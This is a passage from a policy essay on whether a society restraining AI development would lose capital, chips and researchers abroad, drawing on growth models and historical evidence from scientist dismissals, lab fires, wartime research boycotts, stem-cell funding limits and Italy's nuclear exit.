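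Competition between providers limits the threat. Forethought observes that a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains from trade, while several competing companies might leave most of them to their customers. Similarly, one company's refusal to serve a country matters little if another company under a different government offers a comparable model. Two suppliers in the same country offer much less protection, because one government can give orders to both.

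### Data centers and the obsolescing bargain

Before construction starts, a data center is about as mobile as money. The company can choose between countries, and governments compete for the project with cheap power and tax relief. When Singapore paused new data centers, developers turned to Johor, just across the Malaysian border. After construction, the company has spent its money on a site it cannot move, so the government has the stronger bargaining position.

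Raymond Vernon described this reversal, called the obsolescing bargain, in his 1971 work on multinational companies. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains the steps. A foreign company gets good terms because it can invest elsewhere. Once it has invested, it cannot easily withdraw. Local firms learn the business, and the government demands more and sometimes takes the company's property. When Chile nationalized its American-owned copper mines in 1971, Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received no compensation, while Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment.

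Mines fit the theory well, but many other businesses do not. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in tendency for their bargains to break down. Where technology kept changing, the companies' position weakened very slowly and sometimes strengthened, because the host country still needed what they would bring next. Eden and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Mexican car industry, where the government's bargaining power was greatest when the companies first wanted to enter.

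A data center is partly like a mine, because its land, building and power connection stay put for decades, and partly like Kobrin's changing industries, because its chips lose value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, depreciate by 30 percent a year, compared with the 5 to 10 percent that was once a common rule of thumb for capital. At that rate they lose about half their value in two years and about 83 percent in five. An owner who dislikes a new law can therefore leave by not replacing the chips.

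This gives a restraining government some protection, but only for a few years. It can tax or seize the machines already in the country and keep using them while it looks for another supplier. But if the machines run a foreign company's model, the company may be able to disable it remotely, leaving the government with only the hardware. Investors can also anticipate this, so a country that seems likely to impose restraint later will find it harder to attract data centers, or will have to offer guarantees that limit what it can do.

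A society that wants to stop training new models may welcome the loss of its chips, provided they are not used for training elsewhere. But the loss is serious for a society that wants to use AI in its hospitals and offices while refusing to develop it further.

### Does falling behind end restraint?

Suppose a restraining society does lose its capital, or simply grows more slowly than its rivals. Forethought's essay gives one reason to think the gap could become enormous. In recent history rich economies have grown at roughly constant rates, which keeps their relative sizes about the same. If AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, so the growth rate itself may rise. The essay illustrates this with the equation

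Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Take two economies, one twice as large as the other, with starting outputs of 2 and 1 and a k of 0.01 per year. After 25 years the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After 40 years it is six times as large, and after 49 years about 51 times. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so something would have to slow it down before then.

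The essay also raises strong objections to this view. Other countries can trade with one another, so a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them all, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable increase could take the United States to about 70 percent. A leader that stopped trading would also have to build whole industries that it had relied on other countries for, at a large short-term cost.

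The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that countries behind the leader can copy its technology. Forethought expects American AI to direct workers in, say, German factories, because the factories and workers are already there, so much of the new technology would exist outside the United States. The essay concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined effort to stop technology from spreading. It also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

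Copying helps a country only if it is willing to use what it copies. The growth equation is a more serious warning for a society that refuses to use AI at all.

Trammell and Patel add that falling behind may become harder to reverse. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their plentiful labor much more productive. Once machines replace labor, that advantage disappears, and countries' relative incomes per person stay roughly proportional to their starting capital. If a restraining society stood still for ten years while its rivals grew by 30 percent a year, the rivals would end up almost 14 times as rich. If the society then grew at the same rate as they did, it would stay that far behind. In the past a country could try restraint and change its mind with only moderate losses. Copying may still help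 a latecomer, but blueprints are of limited use without the machines to carry them out.

None of this shows that the society would have to give up its restraint. Forethought deliberately leaves out military action, and a country can be much smaller than its neighbor without being conquered by it. Much depends on how fast the gap between their economies grows. Suppose two countries start equal, and the rival spends 2 percent of its output on defense while the restraining society spends 10 percent. The restraining society can match its rival's spending until the rival's economy is five times as large. If the restraining society grows by 2 percent a year and the rival by 5 percent, that takes about 56 years. If the rival grows by 20 percent a year, it takes ten years, and better technology may have settled the military balance by then.

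A restraining society may find it easier than its rival to raise such sums from workers. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labor can bring in as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50 percent of output when capital receives a third of income, and less than 10 percent when it receives nine-tenths. No government would want to tax at the maximum, but a society that still depends on human labor keeps a large tax base that is slow to leave.

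Korinek and Lockwood advise a government that loses this tax base to tax consumption, as well as land and other things in fixed supply. Their model does not include capital flight, but the advice suits a country worried about it, because land cannot be moved abroad and people mostly shop where they live. A restraining society that uses AI widely would do better to fund its defense with these taxes than with taxes on its data centers.

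Weapons can also make up for a smaller economy. Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy, and that people could keep the second kind after losing the first. Their essay is about citizens and their governments, but nuclear deterrence between states works on the same principle. A reader's reply published with the essay objects that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they threaten a state less as more of it runs on machines. Nuclear weapons can destroy data centers as well as cities, so the objection is weaker for deterrence between countries, unless the stronger side learns to intercept the missiles or moves its machines out of range.

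A restraining society can maintain its living standards more easily than its military strength. Restrepo's zone without AGI can keep its old income, and a higher average income abroad need not mean that most people there are better off if a few owners receive nearly all the gains. Drago and Laine (2025) warn in *The Intelligence Curse* that AGI will remove the economy's need for regular people. The title alludes to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil money tend to neglect their citizens. On this view, the faster-growing country might be a worse place to live for anyone who is not among the owners, and a restraining society could attract migrants as well as lose them.

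Governments have treated skilled people well partly because they could leave. If AI makes their departure harmless, a restraining government loses one of its reasons to listen to them. A country that gives up advanced AI and still needs its skilled people would keep that reason.

The disagreement therefore depends on how fast growth would be in a country that automates everything, and on whether a much richer rival would use its wealth to coerce a society that doesn't threaten it, neither of which anyone can measure yet. Rapid growth makes restraint riskier even if the rival is friendly now, because the restraining society would have to rely on the rival staying friendly for as long as the wealth gap lasted.

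### An agreement on chips and researchers

Wildasin notes that places competing for a mobile factor, such as capital, tend to tax it too little, and that all of them would gain by raising the rate together. If the rate is the same everywhere, owners have no tax reason to move their capital. The same reasoning suggests that if every country joined an AI agreement, none would need to stop its researchers from emigrating.

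An agreement that limited only chips or only researchers would leave a gap. If it limited only chips, researchers could gather in a country outside the agreement and look for ways to do more with less compute. If they doubled the efficiency of algorithms every year, after five years a permitted quantity of chips could do what would once have taken 32 times as many. If the agreement limited only researchers, an outside country with enough chips could have AI do the research. This second gap grows as AI improves, so the case for including chips gets stronger over time, while the case for including researchers may eventually weaken.

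Chips are also much easier to control. They are physical goods, and no country can make advanced ones alone without a large loss of productivity. Forethought treats this dependence as an obstacle for a country that wants to outgrow the world. It would help an agreement, because a country that refused to join would need machines and parts from suppliers in countries that had joined, such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Researchers, by contrast, can take everything they know across a border, and no member of the agreement could take that knowledge back.

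Every country that joins makes it more profitable to stay out. The last holdout could take in all the capital and researchers the others had turned away. Rich countries have dealt with havens before. Trammell and Patel recall that in 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats work because today's tax havens have small economies, limited by their populations. An AI haven would not have this limit, and with enough machines it might outgrow the countries trying to sanction it. Members would therefore have to act before it had built up a large stock of chips.

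Two of the six factors, existing weights and hosted access, would need separate treatment. Copies of existing weights would remain wherever people had already saved them, and an agreement could restrict their use only by controlling the machines powerful enough to run them. Hosted access could become a bigger problem than before, because if members concentrated advanced chips in a few places where inspectors could watch them, more countries would have to rent their AI from abroad. Those countries would have good reason to refuse to sign unless the host governments promised not to cut them off.

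## Natural experiments on losing scientists, equipment and foreign knowledge

Growth models and theories of exit rely on assumptions about how much a society loses when an expert, a machine or a foreign supplier disappears. Economists have measured such losses in science through natural experiments, events that affected some researchers but not others for reasons unrelated to their work. Nobody in these studies had AI that could do a scientist's job. The results are still useful because several of the studies also show how the damage came about, and AI could repair some kinds of damage better than others.

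### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In April 1933, just over two months after Hitler took office, the German government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Austrian universities lost their Jewish scientists after Germany annexed the country in 1938. A few years later, Allied bombers destroyed many of the buildings where the remaining scientists worked. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) uses these two losses to compare the value of scientists with that of their facilities. He tracks the publications of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980.

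In normal times this comparison is very hard to make. A successful department attracts both good scientists and money for laboratories, so its output is weak evidence of which matters more. The dismissals and the bombing were exogenous, meaning that the departments' scientific performance did not cause them. The government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, so a department's losses depended on whom it happened to employ. Bombing was so inaccurate that one department could burn while another in the same city stayed open.

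A department that lost 10 percent of its scientists saw its output fall by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how much output typically varies around its average.) The effect of the bombing had faded by 1961, but the dismissals were still reducing output in 1980. In a 2013 working paper, Waldinger also estimated the total losses: the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 33.5 percent, and the bombing reduced it by 5.7 percent.

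The loss lasted until 1980, so the papers the dismissed scientists would have written cannot explain all of it. Even a scientist who was 35 in 1933 would have been 82 by then. Waldinger finds a lasting fall in the quality of the people the departments hired. Good scientists like to work near other good scientists, so a department that lost its best people recruited weaker ones, which made it less attractive to later candidates.

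AI could replace the research that a dismissed physicist would have done. It would do less to repair the harm to recruitment, because candidates would still compare departments by their staff, especially if every university had the same AI. But the quality of recruits would matter less as AI did more of the research. Restrepo's formula, which values scientists by the compute needed to match their research, leaves out their effect on later recruitment.

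The dismissals also affected doctoral students. In a separate 2010 study of mathematics students, Waldinger found that those whose departments had lost strong professors were less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal or become full professors. AI can already explain a proof to a student at any hour, but other parts of a supervisor's job may be harder to replace, such as teaching the student to judge which problems are worth years of effort, or persuading a colleague elsewhere to hire the student. A country that used AI to replace its lost professors might therefore notice the damage only a generation later, when it needed new professors.

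Star scientists do not seem to make colleagues in the same department more productive, according to the review of earlier research in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018). A department that loses a star loses that person's papers, pupils and ability to attract others, but the colleagues who stay are about as productive as before.

The 33.5 percent figure should not be applied to a whole country, because Waldinger compares departments with one another. A talented young chemist who avoided a damaged department may have joined another German one, which would be a loss for the first department but not for Germany. The comparison also misses any harm that every department suffered equally, such as a decline in the country's reputation. A ban on a technology also differs from the dismissals because it drives out specialists in a subject the country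 has decided to give up, whereas the Nazi government expelled people from every subject, including subjects it wanted to keep.

### Equipment that money cannot replace

Losing chips or data centers may hurt a restraining society more than Waldinger's results suggest. Taken alone, those results imply that a country should worry about losing scientists and not much about losing equipment. But research relies on expensive equipment far more today than it did in 1945, and a newer study of laboratory accidents found that some physical losses are permanent.

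Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 fires, floods, technical failures, attacks by animal-rights activists and similar events that damaged research laboratories between 1980 and 2012. They excluded events that killed or injured scientists, to isolate the effect of the physical loss. They matched each of 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career and publication record. After the event, the affected scientists published about 16 percent fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18 percent fewer when each paper is weighted by its journal's influence, and the gap had not closed twenty years later.

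Several checks suggest that the lost equipment caused the decline. Scientists in the same department whose laboratories escaped damage published as much as before. Those who lost less than $100,000 worth of property also published as much as before, within the margin of error. The decline also depended on a scientist's place in the list of authors. In most fields, the last author provides the laboratory and the first author does most of the work. Last-author papers fell by about 18 percent while first-author papers did not fall, which is hard to explain by shock or lost motivation.

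The kind of equipment made a large difference. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment and materials generic if a laboratory can buy them, even from only a few suppliers, and specialized if scientists made them for their own research. For example, a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed specialized genetic strains that one scientist said had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost specialized equipment suffered a lasting fall of about 24 percent in their weighted output. Those who lost only generic equipment produced less for two years and then largely recovered. Their average loss was about 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

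This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Waldinger. A department can rebuild its lecture halls and replace a professor whose life's work has burned, so its output recovers even if that professor never regains their earlier productivity.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler describe the difference with a simple model. A scientist divides each year between building specialized equipment and using it:

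Growth of K = i × G

R = (1 − i) × A × K^β

R is research output, K is the scientist's stock of specialized equipment, and i is the share of time spent building it. G is the laboratory's generic equipment, A is how much is left to discover in the topic, and β measures how much specialized equipment matters. G and A decline with age, so scientists do most of their building early, when the laboratory is new and the topic is fresh. After a fire they must spend time rebuilding with older tools, on a topic with less left to discover, so they never fully catch up.

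In this model, AI could add to the scientist's time. If it designed instruments, wrote control software and planned breeding programs, the scientist could rebuild K faster and lose less research in the meantime. The 14 years at Santa Cruz would be harder to shorten, because animals take time to breed however good the plan is. This case fits Kording and Marinescu's argument that physical work will be the lasting constraint.

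The model also predicts when scientists will change subject. If generic equipment and the topic both lose value at a yearly rate θ, it pays to switch to a new topic only if that topic's productivity is greater than

A × ((θK + G) / G)^(β + 1)

If θ is 10 percent, β is 0.5 and the specialized stock is five times the generic one, the new topic must be at least 84 percent more productive than the old one to be worth the move. If a fire destroys all the specialized equipment, moving to any more productive topic is worthwhile. Existing specialized equipment can therefore keep a scientist on a declining subject for years.

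The data support this, though less firmly than the main result. After losing specialized equipment, scientists used more keywords that were new to them. Those in laboratories older than the median, who probably had more outdated equipment, changed direction most and lost about 16 percent of their output, compared with about 33 percent for those in newer laboratories. One scientist who had to change fields at 59 called the new direction "vastly rewarding." Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that heads of older laboratories also tend to be more senior and may have better access to money and collaborators, which could explain part of their recovery.

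Like a fire, a ban deprives scientists of the use of their specialized equipment, as happened to nuclear scientists in Italy when the country gave up nuclear power. The model suggests that the harm depends heavily on timing. If a restraining society gives up a field that is already running out of ideas, its specialists may do nearly as well in another. They lose much more by staying if the field is young and they have just finished building their laboratories, and a foreign employer who lets them continue then has more to offer them. AI could make changing fields easier by helping experienced scientists learn a new subject quickly, but it would not preserve the value of their old equipment.

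### Chips, data and trained models

Chips are generic equipment by this definition, since anyone with the money can normally buy them. Losing them may even help in the long run. In the oldest third of laboratories, scientists who lost only off-the-shelf equipment later published about 63 percent more weighted output than their counterparts, apparently because insurance or their universities replaced old machines with new ones. The result rests on a few dozen laboratories at most, but the same reasoning applies to chips because they age quickly. A country that replaced lost five-year-old processors with new ones would have better machines than before.

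All of this depends on someone being willing to sell. The laboratories Baruffaldi and Gaessler studied generally had some money for replacements and suppliers who wanted their business. A country under export controls may have the money and still be unable to buy equipment, and then a standard product can be as hard to replace as a homemade one.

In 1989, a fire destroyed much of the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest breeder of research mice, and killed about 400,000 animals, according to *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020). Scientists all over North America had been ordering these mice as a standard product from a supplier, much as a company orders chips or rents an AI model. *Fire and Mice* reports that the shortage hurt most where scientists had no substitutes. For a restraining society, whether a second supplier exists may therefore matter more than whether the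 product is standard.

Data can be generic or specialized. Text from the public internet is close to generic, because a new team could collect most of it again. Thirty years of a hospital's patient records are specialized, because nobody can repeat the measurements. Unlike a fruit-fly strain, data can survive a fire if there is a copy in another building. A country is more likely to lose data because the company that owns it leaves with the only copies.

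Trained models are specialized when they are new, because a developer builds them over time with methods that it does not sell. Once the developer publishes the weights, the models become much like catalog items, and they are even easier to replace than a microscope because they can be copied. Baruffaldi and Gaessler note that specialized equipment has often become standard in this way, which benefited many other scientists. The part of an AI system that stays specialized is probably what users build around the model, such as a laboratory's own instruments, its records of failed experiments and its tests for catching the model's mistakes.

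The distinction suggests that a restraining society would be hurt most by losing the team that built its own AI systems. It could keep running those systems for a while, but it would struggle to build their successors unless AI could do that work too. It could recover from the loss of chips or a published model within a few years if trade stayed open, and it could keep copies of its most valuable data.

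### Cut off from foreign research

A society can lose access to foreign research even if it keeps all its own scientists. Researchers on both sides lost this access during the First World War, when the Allies (including Britain, France and later the United States) stopped exchanging science with the Central Powers (mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary). After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria and colleagues used this break to measure how much scientists depend on knowledge from abroad, which makes their study the closest historical test of losing outside expertise.

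Harvard's librarians put date stamps on incoming journals. By those stamps, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. The postwar boycott kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of them in 1925.

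After 1914, the share of references that scientists made to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent, compared with references to work from home. The more likely explanation is that they did not know about the newer work, since they went on citing enemy research from before the war at the usual rate. Spite is a less likely cause, although many scientists had taken part in the war effort and some had signed nationalist manifestos.

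Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to find out whether this ignorance made them less productive. Some fields in some countries had relied on enemy research much more than others. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from the Central Powers, because Germany led the world in biochemistry, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, who depended even more on enemy research, published 55 percent fewer papers than they would have had they relied only on leading Italian research.

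The damage persisted after the boycott ended. By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war, but the most dependent fields had still not caught up in 1930.

Output fell most when fields lost access to the very best foreign research. Iaria and colleagues estimate that each unit of earlier dependence on foreign work changed output by −1.73 standard deviations when they counted only the top 1 percent of papers by later citations, −0.78 for the top 3 percent and −0.38 for the top 5 percent. A field whose references to the top 1 percent had been six percentage points more foreign lost about 0.1 standard deviations more output, which is roughly the gap between the biochemists and the biologists. In fields that had depended heavily on enemy research, the chance of producing work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell almost to zero.

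Iaria and colleagues try to rule out other wartime disruptions as the cause of the decline. Their results hold when they leave out chemists, who did most of the weapons research, and when they account for war deaths and for fighting on a country's own soil. They find the same pattern within the United States, where no battles took place. But scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research. In the main estimate, neither that loss nor the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. General wartime disruption may therefore account for some of the decline.

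AI could have solved part of the biochemists' problem. A model trained on the world's scientific literature contains much of what foreigners published before its training ended, and it can search, translate and summarize that work. A society with a saved copy of the model would keep this knowledge, just as Allied scientists kept their prewar German journals. But its scientists would fall behind as research abroad advanced, and AI could make that research advance much faster than it did in 1914.

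They would escape this only if their own AI could make comparable discoveries. Even then, they might duplicate much foreign work, and they would need enough compute to do it. If the AI runs on foreign machines, a break in relations could cut off both the foreign literature and the AI meant to replace it at once. This danger has grown as countries have come to depend on a few AI providers.

The importance of the top 1 percent is imperfect evidence that a country would also lose heavily if it kept only the second-best AI model. A biochemist who has never heard of a key discovery may waste years on the wrong problem, and no number of ordinary papers will make up for it, whereas a slightly weaker model can usually still do the job with more time or checking. The comparison holds better for research at the limit of what any model can do.

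Isolation reduced the output of scientists of above-median productivity 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as the output of those below the median. A country that cuts itself off from foreign knowledge therefore gives its best scientists the strongest reason to leave. A restraining society avoids much of this pressure if it gives up a technology but keeps its journals, conferences and AI services open to the world.

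### Colleagues at home and abroad

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 academic stars who died unexpectedly while still active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The decline depended more on whether collaborators shared the star's scientific field than on whether they shared a workplace or personal ties, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that collaborators mainly lose a source of ideas.

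The timing supports this reading. A UC San Diego press release on an early draft of the study reports that the deaths did not affect collaborations already under way, and that the decline appeared only several years later. The coauthors could evidently finish what they had started, but they missed the projects that the star would have suggested next. AI is good at finishing half-written papers. If people still have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, as Jones believes, AI would prevent the smaller loss of unfinished work but not the larger loss of new projects. Because of the delay, a government that checked its scientists' output two or three years after a wave of emigration could also wrongly conclude that the emigration had had no effect.

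Emigration is much less final than death, because a star scientist who moves abroad can still publish, answer e-mail and write papers with old colleagues. If ideas spread through a field regardless of where people work, collaborators at home will keep getting most of what the star gave them, and scientists in the new country will gain less from having the star nearby than its recruiters may hope. But when the work becomes secret, as it does in weapons programs and much of the AI industry, the home country loses the ideas and only one employer gains them.

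Losing a star scientist can even help a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after an eminent life scientist died, collaborators published less in the affected fields, but outsiders published considerably more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a living leader.

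A country that loses a dominant scientist to emigration might see some of the same renewal, particularly if AI helps outsiders learn the subject quickly. But an emigrant can still defend old theories, review papers and advise on grants from abroad. AI would make the field easier to enter without changing who decides on publication and funding. A ban would prevent any renewal in the restricted field, since outsiders could not enter it either.

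The effects on the receiving country are clearest in mathematics. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive. More of these Americans also moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The immigrants' own papers roughly made up for this lost output, so American mathematics as a whole did not grow much. Iaria and colleagues cite this as a case in which star scientists harm others because the number of journal pages and university posts is fixed.

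The Soviet case weakens the third step of the classic argument, that the place receiving migrants gains what they know. The United States gained excellent mathematicians, but harm to the careers of mathematicians already there partly offset that gain.

AI would make this crowding worse. It can write proofs and papers that compete for journal space, but it cannot create more professorships or give editors more hours to read. AI companies, by contrast, can create new posts whenever they have the money. Their fixed resource, at least in the short run, is the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a laboratory's staff already use all of its chips, a famous recruit from a restraining society can run experiments only by taking computing time from a colleague, and the laboratory gains only to the extent that the recruit uses that time better.

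## Case studies of technology bans: who left and who stayed

The scientists the Nazi government dismissed had little choice about leaving. Specialists usually have more options under a technology ban, but the talent-flight argument depends on many of them emigrating anyway. Three cases partly test whether they do: American limits on stem cell funding, Italy's exit from nuclear power, and a German company's decision to move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to the United States.

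### Stem cell scientists and California

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into nearly every kind of cell in the body, which makes them promising for medicine, but obtaining them destroys a human embryo. On August 9, 2001, less than three years after the first major study of these cells, President George W. Bush restricted federal research money to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study newer lines, but only with nonfederal money and in laboratories that the federal government had not paid for. The policy lasted until March 2009.

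Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge, and later a survey, gave some support to the expectation that American stem cell scientists would leave. California Stem Cell Report (2006), a blog, quotes Aaron Levine's finding that these scientists were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received job offers in the previous year, especially from abroad. Levine also reported a strong preference for states with permissive policies in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*. However, job offers don't show that scientists moved, and BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* quotes a warning that the survey found too few foreign offers to support a firm conclusion.

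A 2021 study tracked American researchers from 1998 to 2008 through the addresses on their papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical publications. It compared scientists who worked on human embryonic stem cells with other stem cell scientists and with life scientists in general. Until 2002, embryonic stem cell researchers who moved to another city were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. Their rate jumped in 2003, soon fell back, and after 2005 dropped below that of other life scientists. There may have been a brief rise in emigration, but the difference from life scientists in general was not statistically significant, and no lasting exodus followed.

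Many of those who moved had a closer option in California. In November 2004, Californians voted to spend about $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years. Of the embryonic stem cell researchers who changed cities, about 5 percent went to California in 2003 and 12 percent in 2006. The share then fell to about 7 percent, the average for life scientists. Few scientists move in any one year, so these percentages represent small numbers of people. Researchers already in California also became less likely to leave. Lawsuits delayed the money until 2006, so for more than a year the state attracted and kept researchers partly because they expected funding.

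California could give scientists an alternative to leaving the country because the federal government had withheld its own funding but left the research legal. A scientist who moved there from another state didn't need a visa or a new language, and one who already worked there could apply to a different funder. A state that offered no funding could still lose its specialists, but they stayed in the United States.

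Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found the same shift in publications. From about 2007, the number of papers rose steeply in the first five states to fund the research and fell in states that never funded it. California produced 30 percent of the American total.

The restriction still delayed American research. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how often later work cited the field's main papers from before the policy. For comparison, they did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy did not restrict. American research on embryonic stem cells lagged 35 to 40 percent behind the expected level, mostly in 2001–2003. It then recovered, largely because elite universities found other funding and some Americans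 worked with foreign partners.

Vakili and colleagues found no significant effect on the American total over the whole decade. The two results are compatible because a large early delay barely affects the total. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after the first major study, but more than 1,800 by 2010. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also reports no decline in the American share.

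Countries that restricted the research itself did much worse. Vakili and colleagues compared the United States to 34 countries with permissive policies and ten with tight limits, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy.

| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cell papers | Other stem cell papers | RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
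| Countries with tight limits | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The countries with tight limits produced well under half the share of embryonic stem cell research that their work on other stem cells would suggest. Vakili and colleagues did not trace whether scientists left these countries. Since the countries kept their standing in related fields, many of the scientists probably stayed and used other kinds of cells. A national ban on building advanced AI would resemble the German or Italian policy more than the American one, because no state such as California would be exempt.

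Permissive countries also gained knowledge when no scientists moved there. Almost 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign coauthors. In this field, American scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with tight limits, compared with 1.5 times in the two other fields. Joint projects let Americans take part in work that was hard to fund at home, and let their foreign partners learn from them. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

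This kind of restraint became easier after 2006, when Japanese scientists found a way to reprogram adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones. The NIH, the American government's medical research agency, has asked scientists where such methods could replace embryonic cells and has paused approval of new cell lines during its review (NIH 2026). A specialist who can reach the same goal by a permitted route has less reason to emigrate than one whose whole field is closed.

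### Italy's nuclear specialists

In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, about 80 percent of Italian voters chose to end the country's entire nuclear program, which had four power plants and plans for ten more. ENEA, the public agency that did most of Italy's energy research, cut its spending on nuclear fission from 70 percent of its budget in 1985 to less than 20 percent by 1989, mainly for maintenance. No Italian region could step in as California later did, but other countries, including neighboring France, continued their programs, so Italian specialists had places to work abroad.

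*Scientific resilience* (Stivella, 2023), a preliminary paper, identifies 42 Italian scientists who published on fission between 1972 and 1986. Twenty-four of them published something in 1986 or later, and ten of those published on fission again. Only two of the 24 changed affiliation. Stivella finds that fission scientists moved no more often than other physicists. One likely reason is that ENEA's total budget shrank only slightly, so it could still pay people to work on other subjects, such as solar power.

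The other 18 scientists disappear from the publication record. They may have retired, gone into industry, or emigrated and stopped publishing. The finding that specialists stayed therefore applies only to the people Stivella could trace, just over half of the group.

Stivella also estimates that Italy published about half as many papers on fission as would be expected from the growth of other fields of physics. The average still rose, from about 3.3 papers a year in 1980–1985 (20 in total) to 4.7 a year in 1986–1995 (47 in total), but yearly output did not regain its 1985 level until 1993.

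The size of the shortfall depends on the comparison. When Stivella uses a weighted mix of five other fields, his estimate is −0.56 on a logarithmic scale. The equivalent percentage is

1 − e^(−0.56) ≈ 43%

The estimate for semiclassical physics alone is −0.27, or about 24 percent, and could easily be due to chance. It is based on only 67 papers by 126 authors over 16 years, so a few papers more or less can change the result.

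The scientists who had already worked on fission published about 7 percent fewer papers than other physicists after the cuts and received about 24 percent fewer citations. The figure for papers is too imprecise to rule out no change. The loss of citations is better supported, since it stays between 21 and 25 percent whether the data end in 2000, 2010 or 2020. Most plausibly, these scientists kept working but had less influence on their colleagues, because much of what they knew was of little use in their new subjects. That would fit the laboratories Baruffaldi and Gaessler studied, where the loss of specialized equipment caused lasting harm. In a later presentation, *Scientific resilience*, Stivella (2024) acknowledges that he has no clear measure of moves into new fields, so his conclusion that these scientists contributed little elsewhere is tentative.

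Italy is now trying to regain its nuclear expertise. In June 2026 the lower house voted 155 to 86 for a return to nuclear power and sent the bill to the Senate, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The reform* reports that the bill also obliges the government to arrange training for technicians, engineers and researchers. An engineer who was 30 during the 1987 referendum was about 69 by the June vote. Even a country that lost nobody to emigration would need new people after a gap that long.

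### A company that followed its customers

Scientists in Italy and the United States decided for themselves whether to leave, whereas at the German chemical company BASF the employer decided. On January 16, 2012, BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology subsidiary from Limburgerhof, in southwestern Germany, to Research Triangle Park near Raleigh, North Carolina. It also planned to close sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden.

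GM Watch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012) reprints BASF's announcement of the move. The plant biotechnology subsidiary employed 157 people at Limburgerhof, 57 at Gatersleben and six in Sweden. BASF planned to transfer 123 positions from the two German sites, mainly to Raleigh, and to eliminate 78. Eleven positions would remain at Limburgerhof, and *BASF Plant Biotechnology, Offshoring/Delocalisation in Germany* (2012), by the EU agency Eurofound, lists the other 146 there as lost.

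BASF put Europe's loss at 140 positions. If that total includes the 78 it eliminated, about 62 positions left Europe, roughly half of those it transferred. The rest presumably went to its laboratories in Ghent, Belgium, and in Berlin. BASF counted positions, not people, so these figures don't show how many German employees followed their jobs to North Carolina. The company said it would try to offer those affected other work within the group.

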